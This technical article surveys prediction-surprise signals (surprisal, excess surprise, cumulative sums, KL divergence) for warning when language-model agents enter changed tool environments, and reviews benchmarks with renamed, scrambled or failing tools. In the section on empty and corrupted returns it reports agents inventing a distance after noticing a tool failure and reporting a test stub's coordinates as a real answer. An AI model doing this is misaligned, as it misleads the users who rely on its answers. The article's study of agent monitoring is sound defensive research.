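# Using prediction surprise to warn when language-model agents enter unfamiliar environments

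## Prediction surprise and what a warning signal must do

A language-model agent is a large language model that pursues a task by choosing actions, usually calls to software tools, and reading the results. Developers can train it on only some tools and settings, so it will eventually encounter an environment that behaves differently from those it learned from. Prediction surprise is one possible warning signal. A model forecasts what each action will return, and a monitor compares the forecast with the actual result. Low confidence in the forecast or a large error afterwards counts as a sign that the environment is unfamiliar. Statisticians were already adding up small deviations in factory measurements in the 1950s, and researchers have long used prediction errors to push game-playing programs towards unfamiliar places. Whether combining these methods works for agents that book flights and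 edit databases is a newer question, and the answer depends a good deal on exactly what one measures.

### The agent loop and the world model

A customer might ask a customer-service agent where a parcel is. The model reads the message and calls an order-lookup tool with the order number. The tool returns a record showing that the parcel shipped on Tuesday and is due on Friday. The software around the model appends the call and the record to the conversation. The model then reads the longer conversation and picks its next action, perhaps a reply to the customer. In the notation of *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), the agent has a history h_t, chooses an action a_t and receives an observation o_t, and the history grows to h_(t+1) = (h_t, a_t, o_t). An observation is whatever the environment returns after an action, which for a tool call is the tool's output.

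The agent never sees the whole environment. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office agent whose environment may hold millions of files, along with service settings and logs. When that agent updates a customer record, it gets back only the updated record, a success message or an error.

A world model is any model that predicts this next observation from the history and the chosen action, without carrying out the action (*MLE-World*, 2026). The agent's own language model can serve as the world model, or a second model can. For the order lookup, a very crude world model might assign 99% probability to a record and 1% to an error.

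How surprising a message is depends on which model does the predicting. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, ran agents on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which another language model plays the customer. They compared how improbable the customer's messages were under the agent's model with how improbable they were under the model that wrote them, and the two distributions clearly differed. So if a monitor computes surprise from the agent's own probabilities, part of that surprise arises only because the agent didn't write the text.

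*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that an agent must predict how the environment responds to its actions, which rules out signals computed over the model's own output, including many familiar confidence measures. Oh and colleagues tested three such measures as predictors of whether a task would succeed: the average improbability of the agent's own words, the entropy of its word choices, and the confidence it stated when asked. They scored each measure by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random abnormal case a higher score than a random normal one, where 0.5 is guessing. With GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 as agents, the scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.69.

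### Three kinds of unfamiliarity

An environment can look new, respond to actions in a new way, or stay the same while the task changes. If the shop translates its order records into German, the observations look new, but every call still does what it did before. If the "cancel order" call now only files a request for a human to review, the screens look the same, but the response to the action has changed. If a manager asks an agent trained on parcel tracking to use the same lookup tool to spot fraudulent orders, only the task has changed. The agent may be very poorly prepared for this task, but prediction surprise stays low because each record still comes back as the world model predicted.

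*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) divides one step of interaction more finely, into five parts: the starting state, the way a state turns into an observation, the way the agent's policy runs in practice, the way actions change the state, and the reward. It defines a shift as a change in the rule behind at least one of these parts. Obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule change the picture constantly, but a shift occurs only if the rule changes, for example if they start moving two cells per step. This is a good argument for using prediction rather than plain novelty detection, since a world model that has learned the rule will predict the obstacles' movement.

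In their other example, which is harder to detect, an agent starts on the left side of a room with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the true side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera has been mirrored. The camera shows "left" 70% of the time in both cases, so a detector that watches only the images can't find the change. Once the agent moves, the image shifts in the wrong direction, which a forecast that accounts for the chosen action could catch.

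Tool-using agents mostly face more mundane changes. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists tool interfaces that change over time among the main sources of shift, and notes that an agent's own actions can also alter the environment. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* adds that shifts cascade, because each misread tool output enters the history and affects the next action. It also says the agent should distinguish an unusual output that calls for a different approach from a failure that calls for giving up.

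These kinds overlap. A new task may send the agent into parts of a known environment that its training data hardly covered, and predictions there may be poor even though no rule has changed. Wibowo and colleagues treat this as a gap in the data, not a shift, and they leave open how to work out from observed data which part of an interaction changed. An alarm therefore indicates only that the prediction was bad at that point, and someone still has to find out why.

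### Surprisal, entropy and excess surprise

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigned to what then happened. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. If the world model assigns 99% to "success" and 1% to "error", a success has a surprisal of 0.014 bits and an error has a surprisal of 6.64 bits.

Predictive entropy is the average surprisal expected under the model's own prediction. It can be computed before the call, and here it is 0.99 × 0.014 + 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.08 bits. Suppose the shop changes its order-number format and half of all lookups fail. The average surprisal rises to (0.014 + 6.64) / 2, or about 3.3 bits. Excess surprise is surprisal minus predictive entropy, which here averages about 3.25 bits per call.

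Subtracting the entropy matters because raw surprisal does not distinguish randomness from unfamiliarity. A roll of a fair die has a surprisal of log2(6) = 2.58 bits every time, however well one knows the die. *Mutual Information Surprise* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a dartboard on which every spot is equally likely to be hit. Each throw counts as a rare event even though the system is fully understood. Subtracting the die's entropy, which is also 2.58 bits, reduces its score to zero.

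Subtracting the entropy creates a different problem. If the world model gives a 50/50 prediction for an unfamiliar tool, its entropy is 1 bit and either outcome carries exactly 1 bit of surprise, so the excess is always zero. Only the entropy can provide a warning in this case, and it has to be checked before the call.

| Situation | Forecast | What happens | Predictive entropy | Average surprisal | Average excess |
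|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar lookup tool | 99% success | 1% errors | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Changed tool, confident model | 99% success | 50% errors | 0.08 | 3.33 | 3.25 |
| Changed tool, doubtful model | 50% success | 50% errors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Fair die | 1/6 per face | 1/6 per face | 2.58 | 2.58 | 0 |

(All figures in bits.)

Wang and colleagues describe another correction, which subtracts the smallest surprisal any outcome could have had. This also gives the dartboard a zero, but when the odds are unequal, its average stays above zero even if the forecast is exactly right. For a correct 60/40 forecast it averages 0.23 bits, while excess surprise averages zero. *Anomaly detection using surprisals* (Hyndman and Frazier, 2026) instead scores each observation by the probability of a surprisal at least as large. Every roll of the die scores 100%, so no roll is an anomaly. An error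 from the familiar lookup tool scores 1%. If a monitor flags every observation that scores at or below a chosen level, it will flag at most that share of normal observations, provided the model's probabilities are right.

If the model's probabilities are not right, Hyndman and Frazier rank each surprisal against the others observed, which only requires the model to order the improbable cases roughly correctly. Their rule of thumb is to have enough observations that at least ten are expected to fall beyond the threshold. At a 1% threshold that means about a thousand observations, which is a lot to collect for every type of call an agent might make.

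Real tool returns are also longer than one word. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns each token a probability based on the tokens before it, as *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) explains. The surprisal of the whole return is the sum of its token surprisals. Entropy is harder to calculate because nobody can list every possible return, so it is usually estimated by sampling a number of predicted returns and averaging their surprisals. Long returns total more bits than short ones, so *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) divides by the number of tokens. It also compares every figure with that from a clean copy of the same task at the same step, because entropy drifts as a conversation gets longer even when nothing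 is wrong.

### Randomness in the world, ignorance in the model

The die and the strange tool both produce high entropy and no excess surprise, but only the strange tool should trigger a warning. More experience would reduce the model's uncertainty about the tool, which comes from the model itself (epistemic), but not its uncertainty about the die, which comes from randomness in the world (aleatoric). *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same distinction with a fair coin, which no amount of training data would let a model predict with more than 50% accuracy.

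Research on curiosity ran into this problem early. Its programs earned a reward for reaching places where their predictions failed, on the theory that they could learn something there. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) observed that in a random environment, a program with a perfect model still earns reward equal to the entropy, so it seeks out noise. The standard example is a television that changes channel at random, which the program watches indefinitely. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) builds a small version, a grid of 30 by 30 cells in which half the cells show a fixed pattern and the other half show 200 new coin flips on every visit. Training cannot reduce the prediction error on the random cells below about 7.07. A monitor with one fixed threshold would have to either ignore errors of that size everywhere or raise warnings on half the grid.

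The 2018 study also warned that a weak learner, or a partial view of the environment, can cause the same problem even when nothing is truly random. This is probably the normal case for tool-using agents. A world model that sees only the conversation has to treat whether a parcel has shipped as a matter of chance, while one that can query the warehouse database first, like the simulator of Li and colleagues, can look it up. The line between randomness and ignorance therefore depends on who is doing the modelling. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point, drawing on earlier formal work. *Position* (2025) goes further, arguing that the two-way split does not suit language-model agents, partly because so much of their uncertainty comes from users who have not said what they want.

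That claim seems too strong when the goal is a warning. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the two causes call for different responses, since an agent can ask the user about an ambiguous request but needs to look up a missing fact or hand the task over. In practice, the two are hard to measure separately. One standard method compares many versions of a model and treats their disagreement as ignorance. A company deploys only one version, so there is no disagreement to measure, and the method counts all the uncertainty as noise. A monitor with one model has to estimate ignorance indirectly, for instance by checking whether entropy is higher than normal for that kind of call.

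### Calibration decides which signal fires

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes at 80% come true. For example, a world model might forecast 80% success and 20% error for each call in a group. If 20% of those calls produce errors, the average surprisal is 0.72 bits, the same as the entropy, and the average excess is zero. If 40% produce errors, the average surprisal rises to 1.12 bits and the average excess to 0.40. If none do, the excess is negative because the model overestimated the chance of error.

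The model's calibration determines when the warning arrives. In an unfamiliar environment, a well-calibrated model's entropy rises before the agent acts and its excess surprise stays near zero, whereas an overconfident model's entropy stays low and its excess surprise rises afterwards. A monitor that uses only excess surprise therefore works best when the model is badly calibrated, which is undesirable. It also warns only after the action, when a refund, for example, has already been paid.

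Calibration is also relative to a set of cases. A model that was well calibrated on last year's tools may or may not be well calibrated on this year's.

The evidence leans towards agents being overconfident, which favours measuring surprise after an observation arrives over measuring entropy beforehand. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) tested whether a model's entropy over the text it generates matches its average surprisal on human text. Models that had only been pretrained, with up to 72 billion parameters, had too much entropy, and the gap grew as the generated text got longer. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns such a model into an assistant, lowered the entropy and raised the surprisal. The largest tuned models ended up with too little entropy, although the pattern varied between model families. *Language Model Probabilities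 are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) found that chat models put too much probability on one option when they should have chosen at random, with entropy at roughly half the correct level. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* reports systematic overconfidence in agents as a recurring caveat. The first two results concern stories, code and word problems, so calibration on tool returns needs to be measured separately.

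The two signals may also affect each other. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that language models carry an internal measure of how unlikely the last token was, and that this measure has a causal effect on the entropy of the next prediction. If this holds over whole tool returns, surprise at one step should raise entropy at the next. In the same paper, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text. An entropy threshold based on the agent's own writing would therefore trigger on almost any text written by someone else, so the baseline has to come from normal tool returns.

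### Adding up small surprises

Some changes never produce one big shock. A tool that gets slightly less reliable each day keeps every step fairly predictable, and a monitor that looks at single steps stays quiet, which is the case *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) makes for keeping a running total. The usual choice is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. In the one-sided form that SAS's *XCHART Statement* gives, the total starts at S_0 = 0 and follows

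S_t = max(0, S_(t-1) + z_t − k)

with an alarm when S_t passes a threshold h. Here z_t is the score at step t, standardised by subtracting its normal mean and dividing by its normal spread. The allowance k is the amount of deviation that the monitor forgives at each step. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends half the shift one hopes to catch; a smaller k suits small shifts and reacts slowly to large ones.

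If excess surprise normally averages 0 bits with a spread of 2, three calls in a row with excesses of 3.0, 4.4 and 4.8 bits get scores of 1.5, 2.2 and 2.4. Subtracting k = 0.5 from each score before adding it gives running totals of 1.0, 2.7 and 4.6, so with a threshold of h = 4 the alarm sounds at the third call. A rule that required a single score above 3 would not have sounded an alarm on any of these calls. The zero in the formula keeps the total from going negative during a long quiet stretch, which could hide a later change.

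Textbook alarm settings need care here because they generally assume bell-shaped scores, and surprisal is far from bell-shaped. For the 99/1 lookup tool, surprisal has a standard deviation of about 0.66 bits, so a single ordinary error lands nearly 10 standard deviations above the mean and sets off the alarm. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* avoids this assumption by setting its threshold from held-out healthy runs.

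Keeping a running total shortens the delay before a warning, but it can't make up for a poor signal. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) measured its effect on a related task, detecting the token at which a model starts making things up. With all detectors set to one false alarm per 100 tokens on average, the running total cut the delay by 4.5 tokens. Replacing a simple score with a better one had cut it by 12.9 tokens.

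### What a warning has to achieve

The detection rate is the share of unfamiliar cases on which the monitor fires, and it means little without the false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate can be the share of normal steps or of normal runs that trigger an alarm, and the two can differ greatly because a long run gives the monitor many chances to raise a false alarm.

Detection delay is the number of steps between the change becoming observable and the alarm. Shortening it increases false alarms. In a worked example in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), the alarm comes 60 samples after the change, and trying to get it sooner causes a false alarm at sample 112, before the change occurs. Lead time is the time between the alarm and the harm. A monitor can have a short delay and no lead time if the first strange return also does the damage. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which trains monitors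 to predict agent failures, found that its baseline methods raised alerts just before the run ended. This may be partly because there is little evidence earlier in the run. In the failed conversations and agent runs that *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) examined, only a few turns bore strongly on the outcome, and those tended to come late.

A warning signal can have a respectable AUROC and still miss most failures. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) had language models watch machine-learning training runs for signs of failure. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached an AUROC of 0.67 when ranking runs at a fixed lead time. A separate live test used 100 failed and 200 healthy runs, at a setting meant to allow one false alarm per five healthy runs. The language models with the fullest information caught 22% to 36% of the failures.

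The last test is how much the signal improves on simple checks. If the order-lookup tool returns "Error 500", a one-line search for the word "error" catches it. A world model that is surprised by the same return uses more compute and adds no information. Its surprise may not even mean that the environment is unfamiliar. *MLE-World* kept failed runs in its training data because a world model trained only on clean runs is least accurate on buggy programs, so that kind of model would be surprised by any ordinary crash. Prediction is more useful for returns that look fine, such as a neatly formatted record that belongs to a different customer, but only if the world model predicted the name on the record and not just that a record would come back.

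## Agents given renamed, rewired or unreliable tools

Agents fail when their tools change, and a warning would be useless if they didn't. How badly they fail depends a lot on how developers trained them, and some very small changes cause severe failures.

### New names, same behaviour

A common way to train an agent is supervised fine-tuning on recorded runs, in which a weaker model learns to reproduce the actions a strong model took while working through tasks. This usually raises benchmark scores, but the scores don't show whether the model learned what the tools do or only what to type. To distinguish the two, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, changed only the names of the actions in 16 environments from AgentBench and AgentGym, two collections of agent tasks. They made two altered versions of each environment, one that replaced the names with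 synonyms, such as "press" for "click", and one that replaced them with meaningless symbols. In both versions, the prompt still described what each tool did.

The most striking result came from WebShop, a simulated online shop. AgentLM-14b, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on recorded AgentBench runs, scored 61.2 with the original names, 4.44 with synonyms and 3.08 with symbols. GPT-3.5, which had no such fine-tuning, scored 46, 56.4 and 50.5 in the same three conditions. Scores for models without the fine-tuning mostly changed by a few points in either direction. The one large exception was GPT-5-mini, whose WebShop score barely changed with synonyms but fell from 36.2 to 1.25 with symbols.

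Fine-tuning didn't always turn out this badly. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on AgentGym runs, which raised its score on AgentGym's version of WebShop from 9.6 to 88.9, and it still scored above 80 under both sets of new names. In SciWorld, a text-based science lab, training raised the same model's score from 54.6 to 81.2, but the score fell to 54.5 when the names were replaced with symbols. They suggest that SciWorld has many tools relative to the number of recorded runs, which makes memorising command strings easier than learning what each command does. That is plausible, but the environments they compared also differ in other ways.

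In the failed runs, the shop rejected "click" and told the agent to use "press" instead, and the agent sent another "click". To measure this attachment to old names, the researchers offered both names at once and counted how often the agent used each. For each task they took the ratio

(n_old + 1) / (n_new + 1)

and then the geometric mean over tasks, so that 1 means no preference. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, AgentLM-70b scored 9.9, against about 1 for models without the fine-tuning. In WebShop it scored 0.93. So the agent showed no preference for the old names in the very environment where losing them hurt it most, and attachment to old names can't be the whole story.

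Ordinary software updates change tools less drastically. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, renamed argument fields, left outdated field names in the documentation's examples, and added similar-looking tools. They tested Qwen3.5-9B on 300 tasks from DICE-BENCH, which buries requests in long conversations, and 200 from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Of the calls the model had got right before the changes, 22 failed on DICE-BENCH and 45 on BFCL, mostly because of the added tools.

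A program that compared each call with the tool's schema, the formal list of fields it accepts, caught almost all of these failures (20 of the 22 and all 45). Sending the specific errors back to the model raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.3% on DICE-BENCH and from 58.0% to 80.5% on BFCL. Asking again without the errors, in separate runs, reached only 72.7% and 61.0%. A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, scored 63.5% on the altered BFCL tasks without this repair step and 84.5% with it, so checking the call helped far more than switching to the larger model.

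### Names that move to different tools

*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) makes the environment itself unreliable. Its simulator has 28 system tools, such as ones for listing a directory or pinging a host, and gives them random names like fn_efc8. It also scrambles the argument names, the output fields and the words for success and failure, so the agent must learn what everything does by trying it. An episode has five tasks with up to 100 actions each, and counts as complete only if the agent solves all five.

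Seven of the 28 names also move to different tools between tasks, so a name that used to call the file search tool might now call another one. In addition, 15% of valid calls return a timeout at random, and some tasks must be finished within ten steps of a trigger.

| Episodes completed (%) | Normal names | Scrambled | Scrambled, names move | Scrambled, random timeouts | All complications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
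| Mean of 15 models | 93 | 32 | 23 | 26 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 95 | 55 | 25 | 35 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 45 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60 | 35 | 50 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Scrambling alone accounts for 61 points of the fall from 93% to 3%. Moving the names accounts for another 9 points on average, which understates the effect because six of the 15 models were already at zero. The newer models have closed most of this gap. Claude Sonnet 5 completed all 20 episodes with moving names, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed seven. Claude Sonnet 5 still fails only when all the changes are combined, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did best in that condition with 25%. Each cell covers only 20 episodes, so a five-point difference is a single episode.

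Agents often kept calling a name after its tool had moved. Qwen 3.6 27B did this 3.67 times per task, Claude Sonnet 5 2.33 times and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.93 times. A task needs four tools and a quarter of the names have moved, so an agent can't avoid wasting roughly one call per task to discover the change. Qwen made many more such calls than that. In one episode, its search command started returning empty results, and the agent kept calling it with new search patterns because it thought the archive's file name might have a numeric suffix.

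Even agents that finished the tasks recovered in an expensive way. The output fields stay with each tool when its name moves, so a return reveals which tool now sits behind a name. An agent that wants tool A and gets tool B's output can look up B's old name, call that, and continue until A answers. The seven moved names form one loop, so this takes at most six extra calls. The chance that at least one of the four tools needed has moved is

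1 − C(21,4) / C(28,4) = 0.71

where C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four names from n. The expected cost is therefore 0.71 × 6, or about 4.25 calls per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro spent 23.7 calls beyond the five that a task needs, and Claude Sonnet 5 spent 31.9. Gemini followed the chain 11.0% of the time, against 10.8% for picking at random. The comparison is a little harsh, since both models had identified only 21 or 22 of the 28 tools before the first change, so the next link was sometimes missing from their notes.

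More reasoning effort raised Gemini's completion rate with moving names from 10% to 90%, but Toh and colleagues found no sign that reasoning reliably leads agents to this strategy. A persistent memory raised Gemini's completion rate under all the complications from 20% to 50%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 made slightly more stale calls with a memory than without one.

An agent should retry after a timeout but give up on a name that has moved. When timeouts were the only complication, Claude Sonnet 5 immediately retried 72% of timed-out calls. With all the complications present, it retried even more, and its stale calls rose to 5.32 per task, while GPT-5.4 retried less.

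### Empty, redirected and corrupted returns

Training method also affects how agents handle bad tool returns. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on recorded runs and another with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks itself and gets a reward for correct, properly formatted answers. Both versions learned to use 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing, in chains of up to six calls, for example from a phone number to a name to coordinates. The researchers then altered the environment in four tiers: the wording of requests and tools, what the tools returned, the rules connecting the tools, and the subject matter or whether the task could be solved.

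| Accuracy after full training (%) | Recorded runs | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 82 | 91 |
| Returns in a different format | 82 | 90 |
| One tool renamed to a random code | 60–68 | 79–91 |
| Familiar name kept, purpose changed in the description | 41–57 | 64–74 |
| Tool returns an error, another tool would work | 46–61 | 54–76 |
| Tool returns nothing, another tool would work | 46–62 | 50–69 |
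| Same structure, medical tools instead of places | 59 | 88 |

(Ranges cover the three tools that the researchers altered one at a time.)

A new return format made almost no difference, so an unfamiliar format alone isn't enough to cause trouble. Empty returns hurt both agents. Replacing them with an explicit error message didn't help the agent trained on recorded runs, but it clearly helped the other agent. A separate score, e^(−(n−1)), measured how quickly each agent abandoned a failing tool, where n is the number of attempts with that tool. One attempt scores 1 and two score 0.37. When the coordinate-lookup tool returned errors, the original model averaged 0.80, the version trained by reinforcement learning 0.52 and the version trained on recorded runs 0.21. Training made the model much better at the task, but it also made the model worse at noticing that a tool had stopped working, or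 at least at responding to the failure.

Neither training method taught the agents when to stop. When a necessary tool failed and nothing could replace it, the agent trained on recorded runs declined to answer in 0.2% of cases, compared with 12.2% for the original model. In one run, the agent trained by reinforcement learning acknowledged that the distance tool was unavailable and then assumed a distance of about 10,000 metres. Because that agent had already recognised the failure, surprise at the tool's output would have given it no new information.

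To check their simulator, Lv and colleagues replaced the distance tool with a live driving-distance service from Amap, a Chinese mapping provider, and retrained both agents. The same patterns appeared, so the simulator's artificial outputs are unlikely to have caused the failures, although the check covered only one tool and the researchers still chose the disturbances. There is less evidence on how real services change. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared their simulated changes with 11 official changelog entries from Notion and Stripe. Six entries matched directly, three came close and two were bigger redesigns.

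Developers can train many of these failures away. Lv and colleagues trained on a mix of recorded and altered runs, with altered runs making up 30% of the data. When a familiar name had a new purpose, the loss in accuracy fell from 50% of the baseline to 4%. Refusals in hopeless cases rose from 0.2% to 99.6%. But each kind of altered run mostly fixed its own kind of failure, and training only on unexpected feedback left refusals at 1.7%. Developers therefore still have to anticipate the changes an agent will face, and a warning signal would be most useful for those they miss.

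General-purpose models have the most trouble when a tool's output is altered. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven of them on 15,456 cases built around 16 tools. Each case involves a single tool call and, in some conditions, a decision about what the tool returned. The models succeeded 97.9% of the time when nothing was altered. Average success was 91.8% with altered tool names and descriptions, 77.3% with confusing requests, 68.8% with runtime faults such as timeouts, and 45.5% with altered tool outputs. When only the names changed, success was 93.0%, which fits Gu and colleagues' finding that models without narrow fine-tuning mostly cope with new names.

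Larger models did better on altered outputs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 51.2% of the time, compared with 31.9% for the smaller Flash version, but even the best of the seven models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached only 56.8%. When two moderate disturbances occurred together, success averaged 44.8%, compared with 62.1% for the harder of the two alone.

Success was lowest, at 14.2%, in the condition that removed evidence from the tool's return. This is partly because the benchmark includes cases that can't be solved from the altered return. A person who saw only that return could recover at least part of the answer in all 20 mild cases sampled, 14 of 20 moderate ones and 7 of 20 severe ones. In the other 13 severe cases the information was gone, and an agent that said so would still fail, because success requires the original answer. Zheng and colleagues take the audit as evidence that the tasks are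 not systematically unrecoverable, which holds for the mild cases but not really for the severe ones. Even so, none of the seven models solved more than half of the 48 mild cases.

When faults occurred at runtime, the models correctly judged whether to retry 94.9% of the time and correctly named the type of failure 91.7% of the time, but gave the right final result only 73.8% of the time. So a model can detect a failure and still keep the wrong value.

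### Environments whose rules the model never learned

These experiments all altered something the agent could already use. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) instead tested small models in games that were unfamiliar to them from the start: Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets; FrozenLake, where the player crosses a grid with holes; and Sudoku. They measured Pass@1, the success rate of the model's most probable attempt, and Pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight sampled attempts succeeds.

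Ordinary reinforcement learning slightly raised Pass@1 in Sokoban and FrozenLake but lowered Pass@8, so the agent got slightly better at one route and lost the others. In the more familiar ALFWorld and WebShop, both measures rose. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop in Pass@8 to the agent's lack of a model of the environment's states (what the board looks like) and dynamics (what each move does to it).

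Their remedy, SPA, teaches this without rewards, before ordinary reinforcement learning begins. The researchers first add the coordinates of the player, boxes and goals to the raw grid. The agent then plays, and before each move it writes down the current state and the state it expects next. Software replaces both descriptions with the true ones, and the model trains on the corrected records.

| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Pass@1 / Pass@8 (%) | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Sudoku |
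|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.3 / 47.3 | 17.2 / 49.2 | 1.6 / 11.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 25.6 / 34.0 | 22.1 / 30.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| The same, with coordinates added | 52.7 / 53.9 | 27.6 / 34.8 | 39.1 / 72.3 |
| SPA | 59.8 / 69.5 | 70.9 / 75.0 | 59.6 / 94.9 |

The improvement is large in every game, but the table doesn't support the diagnosis equally well in all of them. In FrozenLake, almost all of the gain in Pass@1 came from learning to predict the next state. In Sokoban, most of it came from the coordinates, which suggests that this model's main problem was reading the board. When the model was rewarded for good predictions during reinforcement learning, instead of being trained to predict first, it reached only 44.5% in Sokoban and 37.7% in FrozenLake.

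Chen and colleagues also used surprise to measure how unfamiliar each game was. They computed the perplexity of the text describing each state, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token in bits. Sokoban's raw boards had a perplexity of 163.9, or about 7.4 bits per token, although guessing uniformly at random among the seven possible contents of a cell would give a surprisal of only 2.8 bits. The perplexity was 6.0 for ALFWorld and 11.7 for WebShop.

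Adding the coordinates cut Sokoban's perplexity to 19.6 without changing the game's rules, so the number mostly reflects notation, which limits its use as a warning signal. Chen and colleagues treat it as a proxy for how familiar the text is. An agent could assign low perplexity to a description and still fail to predict what happens when it pushes a box.

### What a forecast could have caught

Comparing the current tool list with the one from training finds every new name before the agent acts, without a world model. The schema check then catches most of the resulting bad calls, and it seems to have raised no false alarms. On DICE-BENCH, it led to 48 repairs and left 15 calls that it could not match to a tool, which together account for the 63 failures it could detect. On BFCL, the corresponding figures of 64 and 9 account for the 73 detectable failures. A changed list doesn't show whether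 a particular agent will cope, since renaming ruined AgentLM's performance but didn't affect GPT-3.5's. A second "click" after the shop has rejected the first is much better evidence that the agent is failing to adapt.

When a name moves to a different tool, the agent sees no difference until it calls that name and the return contains another tool's fields. A world model that had learned which fields to expect would assign that return almost no probability, while a timeout that happens 15% of the time has a surprisal of only 2.7 bits. In principle, a forecast could therefore separate moved names from random faults better than many of the agents did, though Toh and colleagues did not test one. Wrong calls also do no damage in their setup, because the scrambled tools only look things up.

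Prediction is probably most useful in these experiments when a tool returns nothing. An empty result contains no error message for a simple text search to find, but a model that predicted coordinates should register high surprise. Detection is harder when empty results are normal. A file search often finds no matches, so the first empty result in Qwen's archive search was unremarkable, and only the repetition was suspicious.

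Some wrong values may never look surprising. In one test by Lv and colleagues, the coordinate tool kept its familiar name, but its description now said that it returned the fixed location of the Eiffel Tower, for testing only. A trained agent still used it to look up a place in Beijing and reported the result, latitude 39.90365 and longitude 116.53412, as the answer. Those coordinates are in Beijing, so a prediction of "coordinates somewhere in Beijing" would have been correct. A more exact prediction was impossible because the researchers had replaced every place name with random letters. The only warning was in the tool's description, which the agent had before it made the call.

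## Game and robot agents that detect change from prediction errors

The tool experiments showed agents failing after a change, but mostly did not show whether a forecast would have raised an alarm in time. Researchers working with video games and simulated robots have tested this directly, because they can alter a game partway through and count the steps until a detector fires. The agents in these tests are neural networks that press buttons or move joints, and most contain no language model. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test.

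### Predicting the hidden state of a game

Their main detector runs on DreamerV2, a game-playing agent introduced in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020). DreamerV2 learns a world model, then practises in situations the model predicts. It reached human-level scores on a benchmark of 55 Atari games this way.

At each step, the world model keeps a summary h_t of everything so far, including the agent's past actions. From this summary it predicts a hidden state z_t, a compact code for the situation in the game, made of 32 variables with 32 possible values each. This first estimate is p(z_t | h_t). The model then uses the new screen image x_t to make a second estimate, p(z_t | h_t, x_t). Training pulls the two estimates together, so the model learns to predict what the next screen will contain.

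The detector measures the gap between such estimates with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q,

KL[P ‖ Q] = Σ P(z) log2(P(z) / Q(z))

The KL divergence is the average extra surprisal from predicting with Q when outcomes follow P. It is zero when the two match and never negative. In the earlier example, when half the calls to the order-lookup tool began to fail, the average surprisal was 3.33 bits. A forecast with the correct probabilities would still have averaged 1 bit, so the KL divergence is 2.33 bits.

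### An inequality instead of a tuned threshold

A large gap between the two estimates doesn't prove that anything has changed, since some screens are hard to predict even in the normal game. Detectors usually deal with this through a threshold, but tuning one requires some idea of how large the future changes will be. Zollicoffer and colleagues instead have the world model compute a reference level at every step. They run it again with an empty history, h_0, once with the image and once without, and they expect the following to hold in the normal game:

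KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h)] ≤ KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h_0)] − KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h_0,x)]

The left side measures how much the image changed the estimate of a model that had the full history. The right side measures how much the image alone improves on having no information. The detector flags the step if the left side is larger.

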